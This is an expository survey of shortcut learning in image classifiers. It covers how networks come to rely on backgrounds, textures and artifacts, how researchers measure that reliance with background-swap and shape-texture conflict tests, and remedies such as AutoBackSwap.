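# Kinds of shortcut in vision models: backgrounds, textures and artifacts, and which ones people notice

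## What a shortcut is and how to show that a model uses one

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from pictures that people have labelled. A network can get the right label by using something other than the object the label names. For example, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial tagging service, and listed its five most confident labels for each. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows in a pasture. Its five labels for cows by the sea were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also on a beach, got "mammal" but not "cow".

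A natural reading is that the service had learned to treat grass as evidence for cows, but three photographs cannot establish this because they may also differ in lighting, distance and pose. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training pictures and similar test pictures, but fails when a cue unrelated to the task no longer accompanies the label. The *intended feature* is the visual evidence that the people who set the task want the model to use, here the animal's body. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and a label that holds in one dataset but is not part of what the label means. For example, most photographed cows stand on grass, but an animal does not need to be on grass to be a cow. This correlation is a property of the data, whereas a shortcut is a rule the model uses, although Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut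 Learning* that the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" largely as synonyms.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) contrasts a definition based on test results with a causal one. Under the causal definition, a shortcut is any feature whose link with the label is non-causal and therefore unreliable when the process that generates the data changes. But a non-causal link may still be reliable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both follow the moon. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable and a forecaster could use it. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) gives a similar example from images, a lit matchstick. The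 glare of the flame may hide the stick, and the flame, although officially "spurious", is then decent evidence that a match is there. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends in part on what people want the label for.

### Why training does not tell the two apart

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, written θ, so as to make its average error on the labelled pictures as small as possible:

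$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The procedure, called empirical risk minimisation, runs in small steps. In each step, the network labels a batch of pictures, and the program computes the penalty and shifts θ in the direction that lowers it. The sum includes pictures and labels but not the reasons the labels are correct, so training favours a patch of grass as much as a pair of horns if both lower the penalty by the same amount. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) states that a network will learn shortcut features as long as they help with the training objective.

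The usual check on a trained model does not catch the problem either. Developers commonly shuffle their pictures and set some aside at random as a test set, so the test pictures carry the same spurious correlations as the training pictures. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to this in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that data do not come shuffled in nature, and that shuffling destroys information about how the data vary from one source to another. That information would distinguish a stable correlation from a spurious one, which they define as one that they do not expect to hold in the future as it did in the past.

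### An invented example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated the problem with a thought experiment about cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. Some later papers describe it as a real experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, wrongly credits Beery and colleagues with training a network on cows and camels. The version below, including its numbers, is also invented.

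Suppose a training set contains 500 images of cows and 500 of camels. 475 of the cows stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 of the camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. One possible rule is to label an image "cow" if the ground is grass and "camel" if it is sand. Another is to use only the animal's shape. The shape rule is right only nine times in ten on either ground, because some animals are far away or half hidden.

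| Group | Pictures in training set | Pictures with random backgrounds | Pictures with reversed backgrounds | Accuracy of ground rule | Accuracy of shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 250 | 25 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 250 | 475 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 250 | 25 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 250 | 475 | 0% | 90% |

On the training set the ground rule scores 95% and the shape rule 90%, so a procedure that minimises error selects the ground rule. The ground rule falls to 50%, or chance, with random backgrounds and to 5% with reversed backgrounds, while the shape rule stays at 90% in both cases. A *shifted test* is a test set in which the link between cue and label is broken or reversed; much of the literature calls it "out-of-distribution".

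A learner that made the best possible use of both shape and ground in this training data would still give the same answers as the ground rule on every picture. If the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the ground, about 70 training pictures have a shape that looks like a cow but sand as the ground. Roughly two thirds of these actually show camels, because the set contains so many camels on sand, so the best guess is still "camel".

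A real dataset has much the same structure. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water, so that waterbirds mostly appeared on water and landbirds on land. The dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training produced a network with 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group of bird and background. When the researchers stopped training early, the average fell only to 93.8%, but the worst group fell to 6.7%. Other teams have obtained better figures from ordinary training on the same data, such as the 98.1% on average and 74.9% in the worst group in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025). The worst-group score varies with the details of training far more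 than the average does, so the average is a poor guide to it.

### Present, encoded, used

People who report a shortcut may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is that the cue is in the data, which they can check by counting how often grass appears with cows. A stronger claim is that the model *encodes* the cue, meaning that the cue can be recovered from the network's internal activity. The usual test is to freeze the network and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from the activity in one layer. If the probe can distinguish grass from sand, the network has kept that information. The third claim is that the model's answers depend on the cue, and this is the one that matters for a shortcut.

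Finding that a network encodes a feature is poor evidence that the network uses it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them with the original backgrounds and with plain grey behind the bird. When bird and background had matched in 95% of training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. When they had always matched, accuracy was 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% on grey. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode this.

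Kirichenko and colleagues found the same with a probe. They stacked two small images, a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress, so that the digit perfectly predicted the label during training. In its worst group, the network then got none of the mismatched pictures right, yet a probe could still identify the garment from the final convolutional layer with high accuracy. The probe recovered much less when cars and trucks replaced the clothes and the digit always matched the label. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also complicates the idea that only the network's last step is at fault. It compares networks trained on skewed and clean data and finds damage across all layers, with shallow layers mostly adding the spurious cue and deep layers mostly losing the intended feature.

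The difference between encoding information and using it matters in medicine, because a network may encode a patient's age or sex without basing a diagnosis on it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports that how strongly a clinical model encodes a sensitive attribute is a poor measure of how much the model may use it.

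To show use, one has to intervene. *Reliance* is how much a model's answers change when someone adds, removes or swaps one cue and holds the rest of the picture fixed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a study of whether explanation tools expose shortcuts, needed models whose reliance was beyond dispute, and so defined a *spurious score*:

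$$SC_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\big[\, f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \,\big]$$

In this formula $c$ is the cue, $j$ is the class that the cue accompanied in training, $x$ is a picture without the cue, and $x \oplus c$ is the same picture with the cue added. The score is the share of pictures not assigned to class $j$ that the model moves to $j$ when the cue is added. Adebayo and colleagues worked with hand X-rays, among other images, and one of their cues was a hospital tag they had pasted onto the scans of all the youngest patients. If the model assigned 200 scans of older patients to other classes, and 180 of them switched to the youngest class when the tag was added, the score would be 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class they tried. In the invented example, with grass as the cue and "cow" as the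 class, the ground rule would score 1 and the shape rule 0.

A flawed edit can make the score misleading. For example, swapping sand for grass behind a camel can leave a visible seam, and the model may respond to the seam instead of the grass. The test also works only for cues that someone has already thought of, and it doesn't show whether a cue is illegitimate. Adebayo and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the field.

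Shifted tests give related evidence on whole collections of pictures, but a drop in accuracy alone does not identify the cue at fault. To help identify it, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, also counted which classes the wrong answers fell into. They laid artificial textures over small photographs from ten classes, one texture per class, and fitted simple classifiers to the features of several frozen networks. They compared "matched" pictures, in which texture and object agreed as in training, with "conflict" pictures, in which they indicated different classes.

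| How often texture matched the object in training | Accuracy on matched pictures | Accuracy on conflict pictures | Conflict pictures given the texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The right-hand column links the loss of accuracy to a particular cue. When the texture was perfectly reliable in training, most of the model's answers matched the texture. Park and colleagues trained only the final classifier in these runs, so the figures show how easily a shortcut can form on top of existing features, not how the underlying networks learned those features. The matched column rises to a perfect score as the model comes to rely on the shortcut. Ordinary accuracy can also miss differences between networks in general use. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* compared 42 networks pretrained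 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that models with the same ordinary accuracy could perform very differently once noise covered everything but the intended features.

### Which rule a network ends up with

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the starting point for most of this literature, sorts decision rules into nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Inside it are the rules that fit the training data, some of which merely memorise it and fail on new pictures of the same kind. A smaller set contains the rules that also work on such new pictures, and shortcuts belong to this set. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which still works when the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures.

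Their toy example shows how poorly an ordinary test distinguishes these rules. The researchers trained a small network to separate stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It scored well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, so it had learned location. People expect it to use shape, but nothing in the training images favours shape, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which solution is "intended" depends on who is judging. They also describe such failures as generalisation in an unintended direction, which seems right because the network did apply a rule about location to new images.

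Three rules were available to the network, and it learned location partly because of its design. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it applies the same small filters at every position. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the architecture, the training data, the penalty and the method of adjustment together determine what is easy for a network to learn.

Hermann and colleagues made this idea measurable by separating two properties of a cue. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the label, for instance 95% for the ground in the invented example. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. In synthetic data they could set each property independently, raising availability by making the cue's signal larger or by putting it through fewer layers of transformation. Relying on a correlated cue can be the correct statistical choice,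 as it was with the camels on sand, so they defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on a cue minus that of a statistically optimal classifier.

When two cues were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one, and if its advantage in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This happened, for example, when the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input. Linear models showed little of this bias, one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. A mathematical analysis of a two-layer network gives a similar result, although it depends on several approximations.

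Results on images matched those on the synthetic data. When a coloured circle and a coloured square both predicted the label, a standard network relied on the larger shape, even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved recognition of birds in the wrong setting. The correlations in a dataset are therefore not enough to predict what a model will use. In the invented pictures, a network might still have followed the ground if it had matched the animal only 85% of the time and shape had been more reliable, because the ground fills more of the frame.

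### Backgrounds, textures and artifacts

A *background shortcut* is reliance on the scene or on objects around the thing to be recognised. The standard example is relying on the grass behind a cow to recognise the cow. *Texture* is fine, repeated surface pattern, such as the grain of an animal's coat, as opposed to outline and the arrangement of parts. Unlike a background, it belongs to the object itself. An *artifact* is a mark, an object or a regularity in the pixels that comes from how someone took, labelled or handled the picture. People can see some artifacts, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, but normally can't see others, such as the trace of a particular scanner. The boundaries between the three kinds are not sharp.

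## Backgrounds and accompanying objects

A model uses a background shortcut when it relies on evidence outside the outline of the labeled object. This evidence can be scenery, such as grass, water, or the snow in a well-known demonstration with huskies and wolves. It can also be accompanying objects, which are separate things that tend to appear near the labeled object, such as ski poles near a skier. It is not always obvious which objects count as accompanying. A person can ski without poles but not without skis, so a model that looks for skis is using an intended feature.

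Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, a study of how to pick smaller training sets, also separate the two. They sort their test collections by whether the misleading cue is a background or a co-occurring object, and one collection, UrbanCars, has a version for each. They use the same formula in both cases to measure how strongly a cue goes with a class:

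$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

Here $y$ is the class and $a$ is the cue. A value of 1 means the cue is as common in this class as in the whole collection. In the invented set of cows and camels, grass is behind 95% of the cows and half of all animals, which gives 1.9. In Waterbirds, water is behind 95% of the waterbirds and 26% of all birds, which gives about 3.7.

### Camera traps in new places

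Anyone who read the labels for the photographs of cows by the sea could see the problem. To measure it, Beery and colleagues built a test set from camera traps, fixed cameras that biologists leave outdoors and that fire when something warm or moving passes. The view at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses what to frame. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 randomly chosen locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal, including bobcats and coyotes. They trained a network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even dates, then tested it on pictures that the same ten took on odd dates and on pictures from nine other cameras.

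On whole pictures, the network's error rate was 19.1% at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. But each location had its own mix, so a network that recognises a particular clearing can narrow down the likely animals there. It cannot do this at a new location.

The researchers also repeated the test on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery. The error rates fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so scenery is unlikely to be the whole cause. Cropped pictures still differ in local light and in how the camera lit the animal, since some cameras used infrared and others a white flash. Animals also appear in unfamiliar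 poses, and the network labelled one oddly posed bobcat a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84. Beery and colleagues did not change the background behind a given animal, so their experiment shows that the network does worse in new places but does not measure how much it relies on the background.

Training on more pictures from the same cameras improved accuracy at new locations only slightly: it was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped pictures from each location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Models transferred to new locations much better when detecting animals than when identifying them. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) built on this difference by proposing that biologists first run a general animal detector and then train a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. They also warned that accuracy can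 collapse in a new region because the backgrounds change and because some species are new to the model. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the original pictures, pairing them with photographs from the Serengeti to test how well models perform when the continent changes.

### Swapping the background

To isolate the background, researchers have to keep the object and change what is behind it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this for ImageNet. The shortcut itself was not news by then, and they cite a study from 2007 that had already found an older recognition method depending on backgrounds. Their contribution was a purpose-built test, which they made in four steps:

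1. They kept photographs in which annotators had drawn exactly one box around an object, and merged ImageNet's detailed labels into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle.
2. They ran an algorithm called GrabCut to trace the object's outline, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.
3. To make a background with no object in it, they deleted the whole box and filled the hole with copies of the largest rectangular strip outside it. They avoided software that invents a filling, because it might have learned to put an insect back on a flower.
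4. They pasted each object onto a background from another photograph. In one version, this photograph always came from the same class as the object, and in the other its class was random.

For example, a beetle might land on a leaf from another insect picture in the first version and on a road from a vehicle picture in the second. Cut-outs have rough edges and may carry traces of their old surroundings, but this is true in both versions. The difference in accuracy between them is therefore a fairer measure than a comparison with untouched photographs:

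$$\text{background gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{same class}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random class}}$$

The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Xiao and colleagues tested one copy trained on ImageNet's full set of detailed labels and another that they trained on only the nine broad labels. Random guessing among the nine labels would score 11.1%.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 with ImageNet's detailed labels | ResNet-50 with nine broad labels |
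|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are equally good on untouched photographs, but one relies on the background more than twice as much as the other. Xiao and colleagues tested whether detailed labels might force a network to use the object, since a forest does not help it tell one breed of dog from another. They trained on the same pictures with coarser and finer labels, and the finest labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. More training pictures did not noticeably reduce it either, and Xiao and colleagues did not explain why the two networks differ.

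They also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. One insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Because these backgrounds were chosen to cause errors, the figures do not estimate how often a network would fail in ordinary use.

Their finding that a network "required" the background for about 35% of the test photographs needs more caution. They counted a photograph if the network was right on the whole image but wrong when the object was placed on a random background. The random background could have misled the network, though, or a poor cut-out could have damaged the object. The 35% therefore includes both photographs in which the object alone was not enough and photographs in which the change of background caused the error.

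Their test also treats everything outside the object as background, so it does not separate scenery from accompanying objects. Xiao and colleagues describe two experiments that come closer to separating them. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed objects from everyday scenes and found that models could still predict the missing object from the ones that remained. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an object into a scene where it did not belong. Whether a detector found the object depended on where it was pasted, and the object could also make the detector mislabel other things in the picture.

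### Small objects and unlikely scenes

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. Using boxes drawn by annotators, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) calculated in *Corner Cases* that the main object covers about half of an ImageNet picture on average. Ordinary ImageNet tests therefore rarely show how a model handles small objects. To test this, Fatima and colleagues generated a test set called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut out each object with its box, filled the hole with an inpainting program, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or a random one.

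The table compares objects that cover a sixteenth of the picture with objects that cover a quarter, all centred. ConvNeXt-Base and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and the other three models are wholly or partly transformers.

| Model | Ordinary test | Small object, own background | Small object, random background | Large object, own background | Large object, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
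| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 79.8% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 45.8% | 11.8% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 40.8% | 5.3% | 72.7% | 45.5% |
| Hiera | 84.5% | 49.5% | 4.6% | 74.1% | 47.3% |
| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 41.4% | 5.4% | 70.5% | 48.0% |

Shrinking an object makes it harder to recognise on any background, so the useful comparison is between the two backgrounds at the same object size. A random background lowers these models' accuracy by 12 to 27 points when the object is large and by 34 to 45 points when it is small. Moving a small object to the corner of a random background lowers accuracy further, to 15.0% for ConvNeXt-Base and 1.3% for Hiera.

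Some of this loss may not come from a shortcut. The random backgrounds are taken from other ImageNet photographs and, as Fatima and colleagues acknowledge, can contain secondary objects. If a fish covers a sixteenth of a picture and a piece of furniture covers a third, "fish" is the right answer only under the test's labels. The same doubt applies to their harder set, which uses backgrounds that a network could identify with the object removed. These came from classes such as volleyball, canoe and gondola, and a volleyball scene without its ball may well still contain a net and players. On these backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Base recognised large objects, most of them dogs, 45.4% of the time in the centre and 17.0% in the corner.

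To cover cases missing from ResNet-50's training, Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned it on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of object size, position and background. This raised its accuracy on small, centred objects with random backgrounds from 11.8% to 54.6%. Standard ways of varying the training pictures, such as blending two pictures or erasing patches, improved most results but made objects of every size harder to recognise in the corner of a random background.

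Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how odd the background was. They needed a scale for this, and took it from the classifiers themselves. A classifier's last layer has one row of numbers, $u_i$, for each class $i$, and the rows for similar classes point in similar directions. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

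and the researchers averaged it over ten networks after putting the networks on a common scale. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, pasted in objects from nearer or more distant classes, and tested 35 models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, by about 9 to 19 points from the nearest classes to the farthest.

The steady decline depends on this scale. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance with a dictionary of word meanings instead, the curve had a different shape. Accuracy seems to depend on how similar two classes look to an image classifier, which need not match how odd a person would find the scene. On a minority of backgrounds, more often indoor and other human settings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance, and Bersch and colleagues could not explain why.

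One of the 35 was CLIP, a *vision-language model*, meaning one trained on pictures and text together. CLIP matches a picture to the closest of several descriptions. Its accuracy declined with distance, as the others' did, so learning from captions had not removed its dependence on context.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested three larger models of this kind without further training. The first was a bigger version of CLIP. The second, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, answers written questions about a picture, and they told it to ignore the background. The third, SAM3, outlines whatever object a user names, and they took the name with the largest outline as its answer. They tested the models on Waterbirds and six versions of Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings.

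| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% | 79.6–92.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 86.5% | 70.6% | 72.8–85.7% |
| SAM3 | 64.1% | 38.0% | 51.2–64.0% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training on each dataset | 93.6% | 74.9% | 34.5–89.1% |

CLIP does very well with dogs and badly with birds. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that its training data contain many dogs and do not strongly tie these breeds to particular settings. CLIP may score low on birds simply because it does not link the unusual word "landbird" to the right species, so the low score alone does not show a background shortcut. Qwen3-VL-Thinking provides better evidence of one, because its accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers left out the instruction to ignore the background but kept the same birds and possible answers. The researchers did not test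 the large commercial models, so these figures do not show how those behave.

### Training on swapped backgrounds

The same paper mainly proposes a remedy, AutoBackSwap, which uses background swapping to train models rather than test them. For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours marking which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contained the bird in 287 pictures. A small network learned from these to find the birds in the remaining pictures. A second network filled the holes the birds left, and the program pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds throughout training.

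AutoBackSwap is most useful when the training data contain no counterexamples. Many other remedies give extra weight to unusual pictures, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, so they need some of those pictures in the training data. Roder and Schweighofer removed all the mismatched pictures from Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was then 33.4% with ordinary training. With the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, it was 15.1%, compared with 90.7% when the mismatched pictures were included. The best earlier method, which needs an exact outline of every bird, reached 79.1%, and AutoBackSwap beat it by 13.1 points.

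They repeated the experiment with a new artificial dataset of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training and 87.2% with AutoBackSwap. In both datasets the researchers knew the shortcut beforehand, because the people who made the pictures had planted it. To use the method, however, someone only has to point out the object, without naming the misleading part of the background. In principle, the swap removes ski poles along with the snow.

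The quality of the outlines matters more than that of the scenery. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered the worst group's score by only about two points. Outlines that were too tight did much more harm, presumably because they left parts of the bird in the background pictures. Roder and Schweighofer also warn that the method produces implausible scenes, which in safety-critical uses could cause failures that their tests did not detect.

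### When the background is fair evidence

People use backgrounds too. Xiao and colleagues point out that a person may need the surroundings to make out a blurred or distorted object, and they call reliance on the background a "nuanced question". Biologists who label camera-trap pictures also reasonably use context from outside the picture. If an animal is too dark or too far away to identify, they look at the other frames from the same burst, taken a second earlier or later, and track its movement.

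A little probability theory shows when such reasoning is sound. Suppose that someone sees an animal's shape $s$ and the ground $g$ under it, and that the shape tells nothing further about the ground once the species is known. The odds of a cow against a camel are then

$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid s, g)}{P(\text{camel} \mid s, g)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{cow})}{P(s \mid \text{camel})} \times \frac{P(\text{cow} \mid g)}{P(\text{camel} \mid g)}$$

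In the invented training set, 25 cows and 475 camels stand on sand, so the last factor is 1/19 for sandy ground. If a blurred shape is twice as likely to come from a cow as from a camel, the odds of a cow are 2 to 19, and "camel" is the right guess, with a probability of about 90%. If the animal is close and sharp, its shape might be a thousand times as likely to come from a cow. The odds of a cow are then 1,000 to 19, and the sand should hardly matter.

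A model can therefore misuse the background in two ways. It may give the background too much weight when the object is plain to see, or it may apply the factor of 1/19 where it no longer holds. For example, on a beach where cows are as common as camels, the blurred animal is more likely to be a cow. Relying on the background is sound when the object is unclear, the link between object and background still holds where people use the model, and the model gives the background no more weight than that link justifies.

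Bersch and colleagues found signs that models sometimes give the background too much weight. They examined ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides a picture into patches and combines what it extracts from them. In some cases, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. The right class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A simple rule for choosing between the first and second answers raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers tuned the rule on the same pictures. However, most of the drop in accuracy on odd backgrounds came from pictures in which few patches showed any sign of the object.

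The purpose of the label also matters, even if the link between background and object is reliable. Biologists set up camera traps to learn which animals live where. A classifier that relies on which animals usually live at a location will tend to miss an animal outside its known range, and Beery and colleagues note that rare and novel events are often the most important. Relying on the background does little harm when someone is sorting holiday photographs and the software guesses "sea lion" for a dark shape by the water.

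Accuracy is also a reason to keep the background. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain black, plain white or random noise, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. Xiao and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training, training a ResNet-50 on objects with random backgrounds raised its accuracy on such pictures from 53.6% to 71.5% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. If a model will only see pictures like its training pictures, discarding the background appears unwise.

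Much of that loss in accuracy may come from the editing. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects cut out and pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, so the background still helped to predict the label. It scored 75.0% on untouched photographs, only 1.8 points more than the network trained with random backgrounds. Both networks had learned from pasted pictures, which suggests pasting accounts for most of the loss of nearly 13 points. Plain black backgrounds have a similar problem, because they are unfamiliar to a network as well as uninformative.

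With the full Waterbirds training set, AutoBackSwap's average accuracy was about 95%, compared with 93.6% for ordinary training. This doesn't show that models can generally ignore backgrounds without losing accuracy, because the test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so the background carries no information there. Xiao and colleagues' results on ImageNet are more telling. They found that more accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, yet lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

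## Texture

Cropping a photograph to the animal removes most of the scenery but leaves the texture of its coat. An object's shape includes its outline, the contours inside it and the arrangement of its parts. Colour means hue anywhere in the picture. A black-and-white photograph of a tiger keeps the animal's shape and striped texture but loses the orange.

Whether something counts as a shape or a texture depends on scale. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture packed with bottles is a texture, even though a single bottle has a shape.

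A model takes a texture shortcut when it relies on an object's surface pattern to identify what kind of object it is. For example, it might label anything with grey, wrinkled skin an elephant. Remedies for background shortcuts do not help with this. AutoBackSwap, for instance, pastes each bird into a new scene but leaves its plumage unchanged. Because the same pixels show both texture and shape, researchers have to repaint the object to separate the two. Much of the disagreement about texture comes from how they did the repainting.

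### Pictures with conflicting cues

Small patches of a picture contain enough information for a network to do fairly well on ImageNet. BagNet, a type of network that can use only small patches and not their arrangement, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures with patches 9 pixels wide, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This was one of the results that did not fit the common view that networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. However, it does not show that an unrestricted network works in the same way as BagNet.

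Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on black silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But this could be because such pictures look nothing like the training photographs. So they made pictures with natural-looking surfaces in which shape and texture indicated different classes.

They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They then combined them by style transfer, a technique that uses the internal responses of a trained network. Texture is represented by the Gram matrix

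$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

where $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which local patterns occur together but not where they occur. To give a cat an elephant's skin, the program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its responses resemble the cat's, position by position, while its Gram matrix resembles the skin's. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with a confidence of 71.1%. It labelled the combined picture an Indian elephant, with a confidence of 63.9%.

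The researchers made 1,280 pictures in this way and excluded the 80 in which shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The researchers gave the same pictures to four networks trained on ImageNet and calculated

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

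where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that matched the shape's category and the texture's. If a network gave 300 answers by shape, 700 by texture and 200 that matched neither, its shape bias would be 30%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still had a shape bias of about 70% when the researchers told them to ignore shape and report the texture.

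### What training contributes

Convolutional networks can learn to rely more on shape than these low figures suggest. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had done fairly well on ordinary photographs, but its top five guesses included the right label for only 10.0% of the repainted images.

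Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, to classify by shape in some runs and by texture in others. One set of pictures showed large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in size. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and training time.

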